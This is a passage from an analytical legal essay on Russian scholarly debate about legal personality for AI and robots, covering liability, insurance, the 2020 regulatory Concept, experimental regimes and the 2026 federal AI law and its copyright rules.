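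Filipova and Koroteev look for a middle way between treating AI like a company and treating it as a tool. They find it in what D. M. Mocanu, a researcher at Leuven, calls "gradient" personality, under which a system would receive a particular set of rights and duties, above some minimum, for particular purposes. Their proposal would add AI to the Civil Code's list of objects of civil rights. Some systems would also qualify, by their function, as "electronic agents", quasi-subjects with certain rights and the ability to perform some duties. Unlike the bill, the proposal covers software without a body.

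Their account of how an electronic agent gets its powers is less convincing. They write that whoever creates or registers the system in effect concludes a one-sided agency contract with it. But the system would already need legal capacity to enter the contract that is supposed to give it that capacity. A statute would have to grant the capacity directly.

Jurists don't all mean the same thing by "quasi-subject". E. V. Ponomareva, whose theory Fedoruk discusses at length, uses it for a holder of rights that, unlike a true subject of law, has no duties. Fedoruk replies that rights without duties or responsibility would mean the end of modern law. That is an exaggeration, but the worry is sound, since somebody has to answer for any damage the holder of the rights does. The worry applies much less to Filipova and Koroteev's electronic agent, which has some duties and a human who answers for it.

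### Would personality help victims or shield owners?

Gadzhiev and Voynikanis see liability as the only good reason to make a robot a legal person. They imagine a self-learning drone that injures its owner or a bystander. The manufacturer should pay if the software was defective, and the owner should pay if they trained the drone badly. But nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so a court may not be able to confidently trace some injuries to either of them.

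A robot with its own money could compensate the victim in such a case. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis accept that the argument for personality becomes doubtful if the robot cannot pay. They suggest that the money might come from insurance, and mention compulsory registration and liability insurance for robots. They also mention making a principal liable for its agent, as an employer is for an employee.

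But insurance can compensate victims without legal personhood, as compulsory motor insurance does for people injured by cars. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis offer one further benefit, again from Chopra and White, who thought that finding an artificial agent at fault would make legal talk about such agents more coherent, though this would probably not matter to an injured bystander.

Opponents fear that legal personality would shield the people responsible for the harm a robot does. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis themselves quote Gilles Lebreton, a member of the European Parliament, who warned in the 2017 debate that it would relieve manufacturers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. They reply at length to critics who appeal to human dignity, but answer Lebreton only indirectly, by insisting that the robot have funds. Uvarkin makes the same objection. He argues that an electronic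 agent would need property separate from its operator's, and that the only result would be to let the people who really cause the harm escape responsibility.

Fedoruk identifies those people as the programmer, the producer, the rights holder and the user. She says the owner collects when a machine produces something valuable, but everyone blames the algorithm when it causes a loss. A court in Shenzhen, for example, awarded the technology company Tencent 1,500 yuan after another firm copied a market report written by Tencent's program Dreamwriter. Her example of a loss blamed on the algorithm is social networks whose software blocks businesses' advertising campaigns and leaves the businesses without compensation.

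She also describes the New York case in which two lawyers filed a document citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 without needing to decide whether the chatbot was a person. Fedoruk concludes that once a court asks who will pay, the answer is always a human being or a company, and the question of AI personality becomes irrelevant.

The advertising example supports her argument less than she thinks, because those businesses go uncompensated under a law that already treats AI as an object. If owners can escape liability now, denying their machines legal personality will not stop them. Victims need a rule that specifies who must pay, whatever the machine's status.

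Personality need not shield owners from liability, either. The bill's cap protected them against contract debts, but the holder remained strictly liable for many injuries. Filipova and Koroteev go further and make a human ultimately liable for everything an electronic agent does. This meets the objection that owners escape liability if the agent alone pays, but it also removes the reason that Gadzhiev and Voynikanis gave for the status. If a human always pays in the end, the victim gains little from the agent's personality, except perhaps a first fund to claim against, which an insurer could provide. The status would then mainly add the power to make contracts, which is much less than the phrase "electronic person" suggests.

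### "Not yet" and "never"

These jurists also differ on whether better AI could change the answer. Progress in AI could bring several of them closer to supporting recognition. Filipova and Koroteev call electronic persons premature, at least until strong AI appears, though they would allow electronic agents sooner. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis would wait for a practical need. Morhat thought legislation on personality could wait. His associates Ponkin and Redkina, whom Fedoruk quotes, held that AI could not own copyright now but might in the future, possibly the distant future.

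Filipova and Koroteev's threshold is hard to apply, however. They describe strong AI as matching the range of human abilities and also as conscious. Researchers can test an AI's abilities, but requiring consciousness brings back the criterion they had rejected as too abstract for deciding who is a person.

Fedoruk objects on principle that a tool can never become the craftsman, and that no increase in technical autonomy will turn a machine into a subject of law. But she sometimes relies on evidence that can go out of date. She doubts that machines will ever write with real style and authorial logic, and asks whether this is possible if three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are not enough. A language model of that size was already small when she wrote. Her distinction between technical and legal autonomy does not depend on this example and would be stronger without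 it.

Uvarkin sounds equally firm, but his position is mixed. He objects to present systems because they lack what a person must have. He considers an AI with its own will and interests possible in theory, but says that its appearance would not serve the needs of human society. The civil-law scholar S. V. Sarbash, whom he quotes in support, concluded instead that civil law will have a new subject if robots acquire free will and interests of their own. Uvarkin would need a reason to withhold personality from a machine that met his conditions, and the one he gives, the needs of society, is the pragmatic test that Gadzhiev and Voynikanis had proposed from the start.

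## What Russian policy did

As of December 2026, no Russian statute or government strategy has made an AI system a legal person, and officials have rarely explained why. The main policy documents mostly deal with which human or company is responsible, without discussing legal personality for AI. They show little sign that anyone considered the electronic person and decided against it. *Legal Regulation of Legal Relations in the Field of Robotics* counts a refusal to give technologies legal personality among the foundations of the Russian model. This is accurate about the result, though "refusal" suggests a deliberate decision.

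### The 2019 strategy and the 2020 Concept

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy through 2030 in Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy's stated aims included faster development of AI, more research, and easier access to information and computing power. He revised it by another decree in February 2024. Neither version could have created an electronic person, because a new kind of legal person would need a federal law.

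The government dealt with the legal questions more directly in Order 2129-r, which Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed on 19 August 2020. The order approved a *Concept* for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. The Concept was official policy but not a statute. Federal ministries had to follow it when drafting rules and had three months to propose ways of carrying it out.

The government started from the premise that AI systems act with some autonomy but cannot directly perceive ethical and legal norms or take them into account when acting. Morhat had also started from autonomy. AI systems' inability to consider norms could have supported an argument against him, since something that cannot take account of a duty is poorly suited to having one, but the government did not draw that conclusion.

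It said openly that it was leaving some of the most disputed questions for further discussion, and it listed seven problems with no agreed solution:

- how to protect personal data while allowing developers to train AI on it;
- what the regulation should cover;
- when people should learn that they are dealing with an AI system;
- how far the law should allow "delegation" of decisions to such systems;
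- who is liable for harm;
- what protection works made with AI should have;
- what to do about decisions that rest on probabilities and that nobody can fully explain.

Legal personality appears in neither the list nor the chapter on liability, so the government did not present it even as an open question.

On liability, the government judged that the state of the technology called for gradual work on particular rules, not radical change. One task was to identify "the persons who will bear responsibility for their actions", where "their" refers to highly autonomous systems. This wording implies that the responsible person is someone other than the system, but the government gave no argument for this. It also wanted ministries to consider liability without fault, insurance and compensation funds.

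According to the Concept, the lack of special rules made insuring AI systems and robots either impossible or unreasonably expensive. The government wanted to define when liability insurance would be compulsory, but only after regulators had set legal and technical standards and worked out how to collect the statistics that insurers need to set prices. The need for statistics is also a problem for Gadzhiev and Voynikanis, who suggested insurance as a way to give a robot something to pay with. Making the robot a legal person would not help an insurer price the risk without accident statistics.

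The passage on delegation comes closest to giving machines legal powers. Until 2024 at least, the law was to allow only "pinpoint" delegation of certain decisions to AI, where this was useful and did not threaten basic rights, defence or state security. But such delegation does not require a new legal person, since a ministry could let a program approve simple applications and remain responsible for every approval.

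The government also suggested examining whether potentially harmful consumer systems should have a "red button" that stops them and a "black box" that records what happened. The Robopravo model convention had proposed similar devices for robots in 2017. Both ideas were already common in discussions of robot safety, so the resemblance is not evidence that the convention influenced the Concept.

### Experiments with a human or company in charge

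The Concept favoured experimental legal regimes, or "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test a technology under temporary exemptions from ordinary rules. Parliament passed two laws on such regimes in 2020. Federal Law 123-FZ set up an AI experiment in Moscow, and Federal Law 258-FZ created a general procedure for digital innovations across the country.

In July 2024 parliament added rules on harm to the general law through Federal Law 169-FZ. A participant in an experiment must insure its liability for harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm from the use of AI. When an AI system causes harm, a special commission investigates the circumstances. If the courier company in the earlier example tested its delivery robot under such a regime, it would have to buy this insurance, and the injured passer-by could claim against an insured business.

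Naumov and colleagues had recommended something close to this in 2021. They wanted compulsory insurance for high-risk uses, and they wanted the defendants to be people or companies. Lawmakers may not have taken the idea from them, since the government had already proposed liability insurance in the Concept.

### Zorkin's speech and the draft concept to 2030

Constitutional Court chairman Valery Zorkin gave the clearest rejection of AI personality by a senior official in a lecture in St Petersburg in June 2024. Unlike the Concept, the lecture addressed the question of personality, and Zorkin rejected the idea on the ground that AI lacks will and interest.

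Zorkin was giving a lecture, not deciding a case, so no court has to follow what he said. A legislature that disagreed could still pass a law on electronic persons, but it would have good reason to expect his court to be sceptical if somebody challenged the law.

A year later, in August 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development had a draft of a new concept for the period to 2030, which gave a weaker hint of official disapproval. PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025) described it as a set of principles for future laws with no specific regulatory proposals. One principle was to prevent the anthropomorphization of technologies (treating them as if they were human).

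That principle would count against giving robots rights on the grounds that they seem to think or feel. It has less force against the robot-agent bill, which compared robots with companies, because a company can be sued without anyone imagining that it is human. The ministry's document was also only a draft, so it is at most evidence of what the ministry was thinking.

### The AI law of 2026

Russia now has a federal law on AI, but it is much narrower than the digital ministry's original bill, which appeared on 18 March 2026. The law firm BGP Litigation (2026) described that bill in *The AI Law in Russia* as covering the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems.

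The bill divided responsibility among the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user, each with its own duties. It did not include the AI system itself among these participants. According to another law firm, KKMP, a shop that built a customer chatbot on somebody else's model would be an operator, and would also be a service owner once it opened the chatbot to the public.

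The president's council on civil legislation objected to the original text. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the council's experts found that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. The drafters then removed the provisions on liability and on copyright in works created by AI. In June, the news site www1.ru reported that the drafters had left both subjects to future subordinate acts (*AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, 2026).

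The shorter version moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Introduced in the State Duma as Bill 1271570-8 |
| 8 July | Passed by the Duma at third reading |
| 17 July | Approved by the Federation Council, the upper house |
| 26 July | Signed and published as Federal Law 243-FZ |
| 1 September | Main provisions in force |
| 1 March 2027 | Start date for the remaining provisions |

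According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), the final law has 13 articles. It regulates only large general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, so a small program that steers a delivery robot would probably fall outside it.

Parliament defined such a model as a computer program that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level. The program provides information, makes decisions or predicts outcomes "based on objectives defined by a person", as translated in Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). This makes the model an object of law, since the Civil Code already treats computer programs as intellectual property that somebody can own.

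The phrase about objectives defines which programs the law covers. It resembles Uvarkin's argument that AI systems only pursue aims that people give them, but it does not decide whether an AI system can be a legal person. Read literally, it might exclude systems that set their own objectives, which would have the strongest case for being electronic persons.

The roles of people and companies are also narrower than before. Only a legal entity or an individual entrepreneur can be a "developer". The government's bill had included private individuals, but the final text does not, according to Linux.org.ru's *What the New Russian AI Law Will Change for Enthusiasts* (2026). Specific duties to secure a model, set rules for its operation and document it apply only to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian model that can receive state support.

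The artificial intelligence law passed by the State Duma gives neural networks no rights, though a joke in one press report could suggest otherwise. In *The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence*, published in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) joked that a neural network was no longer a "trembling creature" but "has the right", borrowing Raskolnikov's words from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. More seriously, they wrote that lawmakers would work out later what robots are entitled to and who answers for their misdeeds.

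### Who pays for harm now

The 2026 law leaves open who pays when a model causes damage. In Kulikov and Kapranov's article, Roman Mezentsev, an expert on banking technology, asked whether the user, the company that introduced the AI or the developer of the underlying model should pay. He also wanted bank customers to be able to demand that a human review an AI system's credit decision. In 2020 the government called for a way to review decisions made with AI in public administration.

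In *The AI Law Recognises That Artificial Intelligence Can Be Better Than a Human* (2026), Elena Butaeva, a jurist at the Baltic Federal University, also criticised the redraft of the law, which had cut eight substantial articles and no longer mentioned users. She thought the law should set out the rights and duties of owners, developers and users.

Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, said that subordinate acts would fill in the details so that Russia would not lose time. This may work for technical standards, but it is less suitable for liability, because a government regulation cannot override the Civil Code. A new kind of legal person would need a statute.

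Until the rules change, victims have to rely mainly on the Civil Code's general provisions. In the earlier example, the delivery robot would be the courier company's property, and the money set aside for it would not limit what the company owes. If a court treats the robot's rental as the company's own contract, the storage firm can collect its full 100,000 roubles instead of the 60,000 available under the robot-agent bill.

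The passer-by's claim depends on whether a court classifies the robot as a source of heightened danger. If it does not, Article 1064 applies instead of strict liability, and the company can avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault. The passer-by could then receive nothing after an accident that nobody could have foreseen. This possibility led Gadzhiev and Voynikanis to consider giving robots money of their own. Parliament could protect the passer-by without creating an electronic person by extending strict liability and compulsory insurance to such robots.

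### Who owns works made with AI

Parliament has not adopted anything like Morhat's proposed points 5 and 6 of Article 1228, but the question they address has been on the government's agenda since at least 2020. In the Concept, the government stated that existing law did not protect results an AI system produced without a human creative contribution, and worried that this might discourage the development and introduction of such systems. It asked whether to widen the idea of a creative contribution or protect such results in some other way, and who should then hold the rights. Morhat had already proposed an answer to the last question, but the Concept does not mention his draft.

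The original 2026 bill contained rules on these works, including originality as a criterion for protection. The drafters dropped these rules after the council criticized them. The remaining rule is that, from 1 March 2027, anyone who makes a large model available must tell users who owns the rights to the results they obtain with it.

The law does not identify that owner. Suppose it covers the image generator in the harbour example, and a user again types only "harbour". Morhat's draft would have given the picture to the company that ran the generator or to its licensee. Under the existing Article 1228, typing one word is probably not enough creative labour to make the user the author. The company may therefore have to tell the user that nobody owns the picture. If the company promises the user "ownership" in its terms of service, that promise may have little effect against a stranger who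 copies the picture.

Courts have found it easier to rule on works that involved obvious human effort. In case A40-200471/2023, the Moscow commercial court considered a video made with deepfake software, which can put one person's face on another's body. The company accused of copying the video argued that copyright did not protect a video made this way. The court rejected that argument, treating the deepfake as an additional tool for editing the video and recognising the creative work of the people who had written and filmed it.

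This is the tool model from Morhat's list, and his point 5 would have led to the same result. The case did not test point 6, because people had plainly made a creative contribution. It therefore gives little guidance on a picture generated from one word, and none on whether a machine could be an author, which nobody needed to argue.

The more heated dispute in 2026 was about training AI models on protected works. Article 10 of the new law allows developers of sovereign and national models to do this if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible to the public. Denuo expects such use to be free of charge because the law does not mention payment.

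Authors and broadcasters objected. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chaired the Duma's committee on legislation, told a legal forum in Kazan in September that the article needed more work. *Article 10 of the AI Law Needs Revision* (Tatar-inform, 2026) reports his complaint that AI could "eat" a lawfully acquired work and keep using it without regard to the author's rights. He said that the presidential administration had asked for a way to reconcile AI development with Part Four of the Civil Code, which contains Article 1228. His complaint was about the use of human works in AI models, whereas Morhat's draft dealt with who owns the models' output.
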